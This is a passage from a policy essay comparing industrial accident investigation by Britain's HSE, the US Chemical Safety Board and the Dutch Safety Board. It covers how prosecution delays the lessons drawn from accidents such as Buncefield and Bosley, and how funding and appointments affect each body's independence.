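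Section 28 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also bars HSE inspectors from disclosing what they learned by using their powers, except for certain purposes. HSE's *Information which may be disclosed* warns staff that they could go to prison for an improper disclosure that identifies a person or place. But the exceptions are broad. Inspectors can disclose information to carry out their own functions, for legal proceedings, for a section 14 report, or with the consent of whoever supplied it. They must tell workers about dangers at their workplace when the workers need to know. They may also give a written statement of the facts they observed to anyone likely to be a party to a civil case.

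The defendant's right to a fair trial is a bigger obstacle to HSE explaining an explosion to other companies than section 28, which would not prevent it. HSE's *Publicity*, part of its guide for inspectors, warns that statements about an investigation could prejudice a later trial, breach the European Convention on Human Rights, or give a court grounds to halt the case. HSE acknowledges in *General principles* that the duty to inform the public may sometimes conflict with the duty to protect a trial.

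HSE nevertheless expects that its staff can nearly always word safety alerts and technical reports so that they do not harm a prosecution. This is plausible for an alert, since engineers can learn that a certain type of switch may fail without reading about who installed it. A full report is harder, because the same guidance tells staff to keep disputed facts out of special reports. If a company faces trial over an explosion, its lawyers may well dispute what the managers knew and why they did not act, and other companies could often learn the most from these facts.

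### When someone dies

In England and Wales the police usually reach a fatal workplace accident first, and they may keep control of the investigation for some time. *Work-related Deaths*, a protocol that HSE signed with the police, prosecutors and other regulators, sets out who does what. The police investigate if they suspect that the death was caused by negligence amounting to manslaughter by an individual, or corporate manslaughter by an organisation. Only the police can investigate these offences, and only the Crown Prosecution Service, the national prosecutor, can decide whether to bring charges.

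During this time the police have "primacy", meaning they lead while HSE continues its own investigation. They hand the lead to HSE once they no longer suspect manslaughter, but can take it back if new evidence emerges or if an inquest, the coroner's public hearing into a death, concludes that the victim was unlawfully killed. HSE inspectors must consult the police and the Crown Prosecution Service before they disclose anything about a case under the protocol. HSE may therefore have to consult people whose main job is to build a criminal case before it can warn other factories.

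The protocol calls for a full review with the Crown Prosecution Service within three months of a death. Any prosecution should begin within three years unless the case is exceptional. It sets no comparable target for telling other companies what caused the accident.

Manslaughter charges are rare. Ozdemir (2023) examined the outcomes of 759 work-related deaths between 2008 and 2016. About 46 percent of the cases led to punishment under health and safety law, and 31.4 percent led to no prosecution or no punishment. Prosecutors brought a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, the version that applies to individuals, in only 13 cases. There are good reasons for the police to rule out the most serious offence first, but the time they spend on it will usually not lead to a manslaughter trial.

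### Who decides whether to prosecute

In England and Wales, HSE normally decides for itself whether to prosecute cases that don't involve manslaughter. Inspectors used to make this decision about their own investigations, but in 2022 HSE gave it to lawyers in a new Legal Services Division. HMCPSI describes this as a degree of separation between investigating and prosecuting, and reports that senior leaders across HSE broadly welcomed it.

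The lawyers first ask whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and, if it does, whether a prosecution is in the public interest. In an annex to its first full report, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board listed the circumstances that HSE then expected to lead to a prosecution. They included a death caused by a breach of the law, reckless disregard for safety requirements, failure to obey an earlier notice, and deliberate obstruction of inspectors. The board also explained that prosecutors can consider the decision only after investigators have followed every reasonable line of inquiry. In a complicated accident, this alone can take years.

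HSE invited HMCPSI to inspect the new division, and the findings in November 2025 were mostly favourable. HMCPSI found that the decisions were of good quality and that lawyers met their 12-week deadline in all but one of the cases it examined, although often only just. The 12 weeks begin when an inspector hands over a finished file, so they exclude the time spent investigating. HMCPSI made eight recommendations, on matters such as training, letters to victims and communication between lawyers and inspectors. None concerns publishing the causes of accidents, which was outside the scope of the inspection.

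The reform should make prosecutions fairer, because the inspector who built a case no longer decides whether it is strong enough. It does much less for learning from accidents, because the lawyer and the inspector still work for the same organisation, and the inspector still gathers evidence with a possible trial in mind.

### Buncefield, 2005 to 2011

The Buncefield depot at Hemel Hempstead, north of London, stored petrol, diesel and aviation fuel that arrived by pipeline. On the evening of 10 December 2005, operators began filling Tank 912 with unleaded petrol. The tank belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, a joint venture between Total and Chevron. At about three the next morning the gauge reading stopped changing, although petrol was still flowing in at around 550 cubic metres an hour. A separate high-level switch should have cut off the supply once the tank was full, but it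 failed.

The tank began to overflow at around 5:20. Petrol poured down its side, broke into droplets and mixed with the air to form a cloud of vapour about two metres deep, which drifted off the site. The cloud exploded at 6:01 on a Sunday morning. The explosion and fire killed nobody but injured 43 people and, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025), affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses.

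The main steps of the investigation were as follows:

- 14 December 2005: HSE took over the investigation from Hertfordshire police.
- 20 December 2005: The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, used section 14 to order HSE and the Environment Agency to investigate. It also announced an independent board to supervise them.
- 12 January 2006: The Commission appointed Lord Newton of Braintree, a former Conservative cabinet minister, to chair the board.
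- 21 February 2006: The board published its first progress report, and the competent authority sent a safety alert to about 1,100 operators of major hazard sites.
- 9 May 2006: In its third progress report, the board identified Tank 912 as the source of the vapour.
- 16 June 2006: Investigators served legal notices on the manufacturers of the high-level switch. HSE sent an alert to operators who used such switches on 4 July.
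- 17 July 2006: The board published its initial report, with a full timeline of the accident.
- March to August 2007: The board published recommendations on the design of fuel depots and on emergency response, followed by a report on the physics of the explosion.
- 1 December 2008: HSE and the Environment Agency announced that they would prosecute several companies, as the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board (2008) noted when it closed.
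- 11 December 2008: The board published its final report, which brought together 78 recommendations, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*.
- 2010: The courts completed the cases against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident*. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, put Total's fine at £3 million.
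- February 2011: The full account of the underlying causes came out as *Buncefield*, with the subtitle *Why did it happen?*

The Major Incident Investigation Board was less independent than it looked. Its members included Dougal Drysdale, a professor of fire safety engineering, and Peter Baxter, a specialist in occupational medicine, but also a director from each of the two regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency. HSE's Taf Powell managed the investigation and also sat on the board that supervised it. The regulators' own staff investigated the accident, and the regulators alone decided whether to prosecute.

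The Buncefield board's terms of reference required it to examine how both regulators had supervised the depot. A UK Government summary describes this as the first use of an independent chair and members, and argues that they met the need for an independent look at the regulators. AIChE/CCPS note that Britain rarely sets up such boards, and only after major catastrophes. The Health and Safety Commission, which ordered that investigation, merged with HSE in 2008. HSE itself now decides whether an accident at a site it regulates needs a special report, and who should write it.

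The board still published a lot early on that was awkward for HSE. HSE's advice on what could safely be built near the depot had assumed that the worst credible accident was a burning pool of fuel. In July 2006 the board explained that an overfilled tank could instead produce a huge vapour cloud, and that this called into question HSE's method for many other depots. The blast was also far stronger than anyone would have predicted. A method then in use gave pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the nearby car parks, but the investigators estimated that they had actually reached 700 to 1,000 millibars.

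### What came out before the trial

Within seven months of the explosion, any operator could read how the petrol had escaped and turned into vapour, and that both the gauge and the high-level switch had failed to stop the filling. Investigators had also found that a test lever on the switch had to be in the right position for the switch to work after a test. They issued the notices and the alert before establishing whether this had mattered at Buncefield, whereas a prosecutor who needed proof of the cause would have had to wait.

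The board did not publicly explain why the companies had lost control of the fuel. In July 2006 it acknowledged that its progress reports had not speculated on this point, and that it was trying to avoid damaging any future criminal case. The final report of 2008 also left gaps, because criminal proceedings prevented the board from disclosing all it knew about the underlying causes, according to the foreword to the 2011 account (reproduced in JOIFF's *Buncefield, Why did it Happen?*, 2011). Many of the board's recommendations rested on that information, so for more than two years companies had the recommendations without all of the reasoning behind them.

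The 2011 account covers site management, oversight by managers and leadership, as well as how the switch worked. Looking back in 2025, HSE listed weak oversight and failings in tank-level monitoring, overfill prevention and safety management. The CSB made similar findings about management and oversight at BP after Texas City, and findings of this kind are the most likely to help a company that stores no petrol. The foreword recommends the account to everyone in major hazard industries, and those outside fuel storage probably lost most from the delay.

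Two groups were working on stronger safety standards for fuel depots before the convictions. The first was a joint task group, set up by regulators and companies to write standards for storing and transferring fuel. Its successor, the Process Safety Leadership Group, published its final report in 2009, with benchmarks for preventing overfilling and shutting off the supply automatically.

Prosecution explains only part of the five years. Parts of the site were too dangerous to enter for weeks or months, and the violence of the explosion puzzled specialists long after they knew where the petrol had come from. The delay most clearly due to prosecution is the 26 months between the final report and the 2011 account. In the earlier years, it is difficult to separate the effect of the criminal case from the time needed for the scientific work.

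Buncefield was also an unusually easy case to publish early on. Nobody had died, so the police had no manslaughter case to build, and HSE had control within three days. The accident was so large and visible that the government had strong reasons to explain it. Neither condition applies when a smaller accident kills people.

### Bosley, Avonmouth and the case for a separate investigator

On 17 July 2015 an explosion destroyed the Wood Treatment mill at Bosley, near Congleton in north-west England, and killed four workers. Keith Plumb, a process safety consultant, calls it almost certainly a dust explosion in *Chemical Accident Investigation*, an article for the magazine *The Chemical Engineer*. He could find no official report on the cause.

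The case did reach court, where the lawyers discussed four possible explanations. The prosecution eventually dropped the manslaughter charges. The managing director pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, and the court fined him £12,000 and banned him from serving as a company director. It fined the company £75,000. The case ended on 29 April 2021, five years and nine months after the explosion.

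In a trial of this sort, a court can convict a company for exposing its workers to a serious risk without deciding which of four mechanisms set off the explosion. But an engineer at another wood mill needs to know which mechanism it was, because each may require different precautions.

Plumb's second example is a silo that exploded at a Wessex Water waste treatment plant in Avonmouth, near Bristol, on 3 December 2020. Avon and Somerset Police were leading the investigation with HSE's help, and they had said nothing about the cause when Plumb wrote his article.

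Plumb contrasts these cases with two dust explosions in the United States. The CSB reported on the explosion at West Pharmaceutical Services in Kinston, North Carolina, after about 20 months, and on the one at Imperial Sugar after about 19. Plumb found the Kinston report hugely valuable for process safety engineers. He concludes that HSE's drive to prosecute keeps such information from the people who need it, and that Britain should have a "Chemical Accident Investigation Branch".

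He also quotes David Slater, a chemical engineer and former Chief Inspector of Pollution, who thinks an investigation meant to assign blame tends to stop once everyone has agreed on a cause they can blame somebody for. If Slater is right, publishing HSE's files faster would not be enough, because the investigators would not have asked all the questions that matter for prevention.

Britain already separates safety investigation from enforcement in transport. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in October 2005, after two train crashes on the approaches to Paddington station in London. It investigates to improve safety and to inform the industry and the public, while the railway inspectorate and the transport police still deal with breaches of the rules and with crimes. A passenger train derailed at Carmont in Scotland on 12 August 2020, and the branch published its report about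 19 months later, in March 2022. Separate branches do the same work for air and marine accidents, and they have written agreements with the Crown Prosecution Service about how to work alongside a criminal case.

The rail precedent is the best part of Plumb's argument. It comes from the same country, with the same courts and right to a fair trial, so nobody can dismiss it as something only American law allows. It does not prove that a chemical branch would be as quick, because the rail branch covers one industry with fairly standard trains and track, whereas chemical investigators might have to investigate both flour mills and refineries.

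His comparison with the CSB is weaker, because he chose two of its quicker reports. The CSB took six and a half years to publish its report on the dust explosion at Didion Milling, longer than the Bosley case took from explosion to sentencing. The DSB has also had trouble meeting its target dates. A separate board has no trial to wait for, but can still run short of staff or take on too many cases.

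Bosley also does not clearly show that prosecution caused the problem. Plumb cites the Carmont report, so he was writing in March 2022 or later, at least ten months after the Bosley case ended. By then there was no jury to protect, but he still found no report. The reason seems to be less a delay than the lack of any duty to explain the accident. Section 14 of the Act allowed HSE to publish a special report on Bosley but did not require it to.

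### What prosecution and regulation achieve

The best reply to Plumb is that HSE can make companies act. When investigators found the problem with the switch at Buncefield, they served improvement notices, which are legal orders to put a fault right within a set time. The notices required the manufacturers to contact customers and give them new instructions. The competent authority also visited all 108 fuel depots in Britain covered by the major hazard rules. The CSB, by contrast, cannot order a combustible dust standard, which it has been asking for since 2006.

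This reply is an argument against replacing HSE, which Plumb does not propose. Under his plan, HSE would keep its inspectors and continue to issue notices and prosecute, while the new branch would explain the causes of accidents. HSE could then order other plants to act on the branch's findings.

Early warnings address the complaint about delay more directly. The first Buncefield alert went out after ten weeks, sooner than any full report from the CSB or the DSB could have appeared. But an alert contains only what the investigators know by then, and it is more useful for identifying which device operators should check than for understanding why managers tolerated a faulty one. DSB investigators can also issue urgent recommendations before they finish, so this advantage is not unique to the British system.

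Supporters of prosecution also argue that it deters other companies. HSE says the Buncefield fines set a precedent for accountability in major hazard industries. Fines of that size may well get a board's attention, but HSE gives no measure of what they prevented. The £75,000 fine after four deaths at Bosley seems much less likely to change how a large company behaves. The legal scholar Almond argues in *Workplace Safety and Criminalisation* that both health and safety offences and corporate manslaughter are limited in practice, because how they work depends so heavily on context. Prosecution probably deters some companies some of the time, but none of this evidence shows how many.

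Whatever effect prosecution has on other companies, someone whose relative died because an employer ignored the law may reasonably want a court to say so, which a no-blame investigation cannot do. HSE's prosecutors must take bereaved families' views into account, though they do not have to follow them. HSE used to wait for the inquest before charging anyone with a safety offence, unless waiting would harm the case, according to *Work-related deaths*, the guidance on timing. The police, prosecutors and regulators changed this approach in 2011. In an explanation carried by Wired-Gov, they said the change should bring some cases to court sooner and support bereaved families.

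Families may want both a conviction and an explanation of what happened. At Bosley they waited almost six years for a sentence, after a trial that aired four possible causes. A separate technical report would not have prevented the prosecution, but it might have made the trial harder to run if jurors had read it or the defence had used it to dispute the prosecution's account. The transport branches manage this risk through their agreements with prosecutors, and a chemical branch would need the same.

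Those agreements take work to maintain. Scottish prosecutors, police and regulators revised their own protocol on work-related deaths in 2025. According to Burness Paull's *New work related deaths protocol agreed between Crown Office and regulators*, they drew on their experience of the Stonehaven derailment (the Carmont accident) and wanted to make investigations more efficient and work together better. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch had reported on that accident promptly, but the other organisations still found ways to improve how they handled such cases.

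Parliament could also require HSE to publish the technical cause of every fatal explosion within a fixed time after criminal proceedings end, which would be cheaper than a new branch. If that duty had existed, engineers could have expected an account of Bosley soon after April 2021. They would still have waited six years for it, and avoiding that wait would have required an investigator who could publish before the trial.

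## Who can each body criticise, and who can weaken it?

A separate investigator could publish before the trial. Without needing HSE to approve the wording, it could also report that HSE's inspectors had missed a danger.

An investigation body is usefully independent only if it can criticise the regulator and nobody with a stake in its findings can stop its work, cut off its funding or steer it. A body can meet one condition without the other. The CSB has openly criticised OSHA for two decades, but its board seats depend on a President who wants to close the agency.

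### When the regulator is part of the cause

On 5 January 2011 a fire destroyed Chemie-Pack, a company that stored, mixed and packed chemicals in the same industrial area at Moerdijk as the Shell plant that exploded three years later. Workers had been thawing a frozen pump outdoors with a gas burner, and flammable liquid caught fire. Containers of chemicals in the yard fed it, and the smoke drifted over towns to the north.

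In its February 2012 report, the DSB traced the fire to unsafe working practices at the company and then examined the authorities that should have noticed them. The municipality of Moerdijk had issued the environmental permit and supervised the site alongside other bodies such as the Labour Inspectorate. Officials had visited repeatedly but had not made the company work safely or follow the storage rules. Part of the trouble was surely that a fairly small municipality had to write and enforce the permit for a complicated chemical business.

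The municipality could hardly have investigated this impartially. National inspectorates were better placed, and one had already reported on the emergency response in 2011. But each inspectorate belongs to a ministry and covers only its own part of the law. The DSB could look at the company, the municipality and the inspectorates together, and it had no permit or inspection record of its own to defend.

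Britain got a similar finding about HSE only because ministers arranged for someone other than HSE to investigate. On 11 May 2004 an explosion brought down an ICL Plastics group factory in Maryhill, Glasgow, killing nine people and injuring more than 30. Liquefied petroleum gas had leaked from a corroded pipe under the yard, collected in the basement and ignited. Two companies in the group pleaded guilty to safety offences in 2007, and the court fined them £400,000 in total. Because they pleaded guilty, no trial examined in public what HSE had known about the pipe.

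The British and Scottish governments then set up a joint public inquiry under Lord Gill, a senior Scottish judge, who reported in July 2009. In the late 1980s an HSE inspector had recommended digging up the pipe to check its condition, but the company did not do so and HSE did not insist. Gill concluded that HSE had underestimated the danger of buried gas pipes and failed to follow up properly at the site.

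HSE could have reconstructed all of this, since much of the evidence was in its own files. But the criminal investigation was looking for evidence against the companies, and an account of HSE's lapse might have helped their defence. A regulator that prosecutes therefore has a reason besides embarrassment to keep quiet about its own mistakes, at least until the case is over. HSE can criticise itself, as the Buncefield reports showed, but the board behind them had an outside chair and was explicitly instructed to examine the regulators.

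In the United States, the CSB did not need anyone's permission to examine OSHA after the Texas City refinery explosion. Its 2007 report covered OSHA's record as well as BP's. In the years before the explosion, OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after workers had died there, but had not carried out a planned, comprehensive inspection of how the refinery controlled its process hazards. Between 1995 and the explosion, OSHA made only nine such inspections in the industries it was targeting, none at a refinery. The CSB recommended that OSHA inspect refineries under a national programme and train more inspectors to do this.

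Anyone at OSHA could have counted those inspections, but the agency's case against BP did not include the number. The Department of Labor's inspector general, who audits OSHA, might have examined it, but an auditor would not normally link the figure to the causes of one explosion.

At all three sites the regulator already held the most important facts about its own role, but exposing them took somebody with a reason to look for them and the freedom to publish them. These cases cannot show how often a separate board finds such failures, because somebody found them in every case. They do show that Britain depends on ministers to commission each investigation, while the Dutch and American boards can start their own.

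The DSB has continued to examine the authorities. Schelfhout and colleagues describe an investigation, published in 2023, of how well the authorities protect residents from long-term industrial emissions near sites such as the Tata Steel works. The DSB did not need an explosion to open this investigation. It looked at whether officials consider residents' health when they issue permits and check emissions, and concluded that the protection had to improve.

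### Who appoints, who pays and who gives orders

All three bodies depend on their governments for their members and most of their money. The rules differ mainly in how many people must agree to a change.

| | CSB | DSB | HSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Crown, by royal decree, after hearing the DSB | The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, who consults employers, unions and local authorities on some seats |
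| Grounds for removal | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Unfitness, incompetence or other serious personal reasons | Long absence, bankruptcy, incapacity or unfitness |
| Money | A sum that Congress votes each year | A yearly contribution from the Ministry of Justice and Security, whose minister approves the budget | A grant from the Department for Work and Pensions, plus fees from companies |
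| Instructions | The EPA and the Department of Labor may give none | The justice minister may not set policy rules for its work, but a minister may stop an investigation on national security grounds | The minister may give directions, but not about enforcement in a particular case |

The grounds for removing board members look similar, and they matter less than the other rules. A government can weaken a board without dismissing anyone if it can leave seats empty or withhold money.

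### The DSB and the justice ministry

The Dutch arrangement has an obvious weakness, because the justice minister approves the budget of a body that investigates the government, including the minister's own department.

By the end of 2019 the DSB had spent its reserves and had slightly negative equity. It asked the ministry for an extra €1.5 million a year, but the ministry refused in 2020 because the pandemic had left no money for it. The ministry and the DSB then acknowledged in a joint paper that the regular contribution of €13.4 million no longer covered the work. In 2022 the ministry granted the increase, starting in 2023. Three years was a long wait for an increase of about a tenth, but nothing suggests that the ministry was punishing the DSB for its findings.

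The ministry paid separately for two very large investigations that the government had requested. It provided about €9 million for the DSB's work on COVID-19 and about €1.7 million for an investigation into how the state protects people threatened by criminals. The extra money let the DSB hire temporary staff so that its ordinary investigations could continue. According to Schelfhout and colleagues, the DSB insisted on knowing how much money it would have before deciding whether to start the pandemic investigation.

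That was financially prudent, but it also gave the ministry some influence over whether the DSB would investigate the government's handling of a crisis. If an investigation is too expensive for the DSB's normal budget, the DSB may in practice need the ministry's agreement. A government could hold back investigations without refusing any, by funding the ones it wants generously and the rest slowly.

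Schelfhout and colleagues interviewed board members, investigators and ministry officials, none of whom could give an example of attempted interference by the ministry or anyone else. This evidence is limited because the ministry had commissioned the evaluation, and people on both sides of a friendly relationship may not notice mild pressure. The DSB's conduct is better evidence of its independence. In 2023 it reported that the system that protects threatened people had to be better prepared and equipped for threats from organised crime, even though the justice ministry is responsible for that system and paid for the investigation.

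The evaluators were more worried that hardly anyone challenges the DSB's strategy, because the ministry keeps so much distance. Unlike several other Dutch public institutes, the DSB has no supervisory or advisory council. The evaluators suggested an outside advisory group to act as a critical friend. They also proposed that the DSB start large investigations from its ordinary budget, with the ministry guaranteeing to cover any overrun. This would be an improvement, because the DSB could begin work before it had to discuss money.

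The DSB can save little for a bad year. Its reserve may not exceed 15 percent of its average yearly contribution, and it had to return surpluses to the ministry from 2021 to 2023. A minister could therefore weaken it within a couple of budgets, without changing the law.

### HSE and its minister

HSE's sponsor is the Department for Work and Pensions, which passes on the government's money and agrees plans with HSE. The department's minister answers for HSE in Parliament and may direct it in general terms, but cannot tell it to drop a case against a particular company. This limit protects prosecutions fairly well but does little to protect the investigation of causes, because the minister and HSE can reduce the staff and time for that work without interfering in any case.

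HSE's government grant fell by nearly half in the ten years after 2010, and fees made up part of the loss. Since 2012 HSE has charged companies by the hour for its work when an inspector finds a material breach of the law. An official review in 2014 by Martin Temple, who later became HSE's chair, warned that this scheme was damaging HSE's reputation for impartiality. The scheme earns HSE nothing when an inspector finds a dangerous practice that breaks no rule. It would be unfair to assume that the fees influence inspectors, but a company that suspects they do will be less open with them, and investigators need that openness to find causes.

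### Six attempts to close the CSB

President Trump has proposed ending the CSB's funding in every budget of both his terms. His proposal for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, was the sixth (Sherwood 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

The White House gives two reasons. It considers the CSB "redundant" because the EPA and OSHA already have the authority to do its work, and it calls the CSB "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the President's right to oversee the executive branch.

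The complaint about duplication has some merit, since all three agencies may send people to the same wrecked plant and interview the same operators. But Congress set up the CSB because it was frustrated that the existing agencies were not investigating major chemical disasters adequately, according to News and Sentinel's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (Dake, 2026) quotes John Bresland, a former CSB chair, who argues that no other agency is designed to draw the deeper lessons from such accidents and publish them. Bresland has an interest in defending his old agency, but the Texas City accident supports his argument, because without the CSB the main investigator would have been OSHA, whose own inspections were at issue.

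The constitutional objection concerns the rule that the President may remove CSB members only for specified reasons, and it does not lead to a budget of zero. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, but left the bureau in place. If a court treated the CSB the same way, the President could dismiss its members at will, and the agency would continue. This would badly damage its independence from the White House, but it would remain separate from OSHA and the EPA.

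Congress has rejected every proposal to close the CSB. For fiscal 2026, the House first proposed $8.2 million for the agency. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that included $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress settled on $14 million, in a bill that also funded much larger agencies. That bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, and President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. In *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding puts the cut from the previous year at $400,000 and expects the CSB's main work to continue much as before.

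The same contest began again within months, when the President requested nothing for fiscal 2027. The House bill originally provided about $8 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculated was $6 million less than the year before. The tank at the Longview paper mill failed on 26 May, and eight days later the committee adopted an amendment by Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, restoring the full $14 million (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026)). Dake reported that members of both parties supported the amendment.

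Congress did not finish the full-year budget before October. On 2 September the President signed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law continues spending at the fiscal 2026 rate, according to the text from the U.S. Congress, so the CSB has been operating on about $14 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that covers the CSB on 12 November, calling it a step towards completing the full-year budget. The CSB therefore still has funding in fiscal 2027, but that funding runs out within days.

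Short-term budgets are awkward for an investigator. A CSB investigation usually takes six to 18 months and sometimes longer, so staff will normally face at least one budget deadline before they finish. When the Longview investigation began, the CSB had money for only the next four months. An experienced engineer with other offers might well hesitate to join an agency that the President tries to close every year, even if Congress always funds it.

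Threats of closure could also make the CSB more timid, but it has shown little sign of this. In September 2026 it published findings on a furnace explosion at Shell's polymer plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026) reported that eleven administrative controls, meaning safeguards that rely on people following procedures, had failed to keep flammable gas out of the furnace. In November the CSB repeated a warning about remote isolation equipment, which lets operators shut off a leak from a safe distance. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reported that the CSB's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on this equipment had been open for more than two years, so repeating the warning probably did not win the agency favour with the administration.

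### Is a small separate body easier to abolish?

Separation does make the CSB an easier target in one respect. It has its own line in the federal budget, so a President can propose to delete it without dismissing any OSHA inspectors. HSE's accident investigators also inspect factories and enforce the law, so a government could not get rid of them without losing inspectors and having to explain who would replace them.

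However, a separate budget line also makes a cut easy to see and oppose. The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members sent Congress nearly 850 messages about the CSB's fiscal 2026 funding, could ask for one specific sum (NSPE). Gluesenkamp Perez could restore the money with a single amendment. By contrast, HSE's grant shrank over a decade without Parliament ever voting on how many people should investigate explosions. A regulator's investigators are safer from abolition than the CSB's, but they may be more exposed to slow decline because few people outside the regulator would notice it.

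Being small and separate is not enough to put a board in danger, because the DSB is both and Schelfhout and colleagues describe its independence as respected and secure, despite its money troubles. The DSB spent €15.6 million in 2023, close to the CSB's budget, and has about 80 staff to the CSB's fewer than 50. But the CSB also faces a President who objects to independent agencies on principle, and a budget process that gives him a new chance to abolish it every year. A Dutch government could cut its contribution to the DSB, but parliament would have to repeal a Kingdom Act to abolish the board.

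The six failed attempts are good evidence that Congress values the CSB, and its support is broad. Longview alone doesn't explain the latest rescue, because Congress had already kept the agency going in January 2026, four months before the tank failed. But that support has not always been prompt. Congress left the CSB without money for its first eight years, and in both recent budgets the House first proposed cutting its funding by more than 40 percent.

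Congress cannot fill the CSB's seats by itself, because the Senate can only confirm people the President has nominated. Catherine Sandoval resigned from the Board in July 2025, leaving two members nominated by President Biden: Steve Owens, the chair, and Sylvia Johnson. By June 2026 President Trump had chosen not to fill any of the three empty seats, according to Sherwood. Safety+Health described the Board as lacking a quorum, but the two members can still approve reports if they agree.

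Both CSB members' terms end in February 2027, and the board's founding law has no clause letting members stay until a successor arrives. Unless the President nominates someone and the Senate confirms them before then, the CSB could have its $14 million and its investigators but nobody with the authority to approve their reports, even if no one votes to abolish it.

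## What is gained and lost by covering many sectors?

The DSB's position is more secure than the CSB's, but it has to spread about 80 people over almost every sector. With the same staff, a board that covers a wider range of accidents has less time to understand each one.

Schelfhout and colleagues, from the consultancy Andersson Elffers Felix, show how the DSB manages this. Their evaluation, which Dutch law requires every five years, came out in October 2024 and covers 2019 to 2023. They read the DSB's documents and data, interviewed people inside and outside it, and held two workshops with twelve of its staff. They also looked closely at three investigations, into a collision at sea, an aircraft engine failure and the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each one, they spoke to the DSB's investigators and to one organisation that the DSB had investigated. None of the three was about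 an industrial accident, so the evaluation is a better guide to the DSB as a whole than to how well it understands a chemical plant.

### Where the DSB's time goes

Between 2019 and 2023 the DSB completed about 130 investigations a year. Shipping accounted for 69 percent of them, aviation for about a quarter and industry for 2 percent. Over the five years, it completed at most three investigations in each of rail, construction, crisis management, digital safety and animal safety.

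The total is misleading, because most of these were not investigations in the ordinary sense. In nine cases out of ten, the law obliged the DSB to look into an incident at sea or in the air, but the cause was soon clear and there was little to learn. The DSB then wrote a short account and published it in a periodic round-up. Figures from Schelfhout and colleagues show how little work such a case takes:

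| Type of investigation | Completed, 2019–2023 | Average hours per case, by year |
|---|---|---|
| Incident not extensively investigated | 606 | 12 to 26 |
| Short investigation with its own report | 40 | 1,100 to 2,200 |
| Major investigation | 22 | 4,000 to 19,000 |

The brief cases took only about 5 percent of investigators' recorded hours. Counting every case equally can also hide a decline. From 2019 to 2022, the yearly total of cases rose from 87 to 111, while major investigations fell from nine to two.

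This is why the DSB's count is a poor measure of its productivity compared with the CSB's, although the two have similar budgets. *The investigation process following major technological accidents* (2018), by a discussion group at the French Institute for an Industrial Safety Culture (ICSI), puts the number of French industrial accidents serious enough to report to the European Commission at 21 in three years. It describes this as comparable to the CSB's caseload, which would mean about seven CSB cases a year. The DSB finished about twelve short and major investigations a year. The two bodies may well do a similar amount of serious work, but the comparison is rough without figures for the CSB's hours.

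The CSB and the DSB differ much more in what they investigate. The CSB goes to sugar refineries, paper mills and oil refineries, but always because dangerous material has escaped, burned or exploded. What its staff learned about dust for the 2006 study was useful at Imperial Sugar and Didion Milling. The DSB's 2 percent amounts to two or three industrial cases a year, which may have little in common.

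According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Dutch Safety Board (DSB) started 140 investigations in 2025 and completed 156. Of those completed, 139 were brief shipping and aviation cases, and three were in industry. The DSB had the equivalent of 78 full-time staff, and its other work included a collapsed tower in Valkenburg, the safety of migrant workers, and children in the asylum system.

The same report lists 530 notifications of accidents and incidents: 254 from shipping, 247 from aviation, 28 from rail and one from industry. DSB staff hear about minor incidents in shipping and aviation every working day, but rarely about the smaller leaks and fires that the Labour Inspectorate investigates, because industrial companies have to notify the DSB only of major accidents. Staff could learn from those leaks and fires how chemical plants normally go wrong.

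### COVID-19, and what extra money could not buy

In May 2020 the DSB agreed, at the government's request, to investigate the Dutch response to COVID-19. In the first of three reports, it found that the country was poorly prepared for a long crisis. In the second, it concluded that the effects of compulsory masks, school closures and the curfew remained uncertain because the government had not monitored them well enough. In the third, which covered the whole crisis, it criticised the government for treating the crisis mainly as a health emergency. Ministers had tightened and relaxed the rules largely according to the number of occupied intensive-care beds, and had paid less attention to delayed medical treatment and long COVID.

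No transport or chemical board could have taken this on. The investigators also had to work out how to study an ongoing crisis that affected them too. They phoned several of the main decision-makers every week and recorded what each thought at the time. In an ordinary investigation, witnesses must reconstruct their reasoning months later, when they already know the outcome.

The DSB's staff spent 47,526 hours on the three COVID-19 reports, about 35 percent of all the time they gave to major investigations from 2020 to 2023, which left much less time for other work. The DSB completed six to eight major investigations a year between 2014 and 2018, but only two or three a year from 2021 to 2023. Schelfhout and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the pandemic work, along with a decision to clear a backlog of short investigations. They add that each COVID-19 report combined several smaller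 studies, so output fell less than the number of investigations did.

The separate €9 million from the justice ministry was supposed to prevent this. The DSB spent about half of it on its own employees' time, which should have freed money to hire replacements for other cases. It hired temporary staff but still started fewer new investigations and ended those years with money left over. A temporary researcher can read documents and take notes within weeks, but cannot quickly replace someone who has run several investigations. For a board with a few dozen investigators, the number of experienced people limits how many large subjects it can handle at once, even with generous government funding.

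### What breadth makes possible

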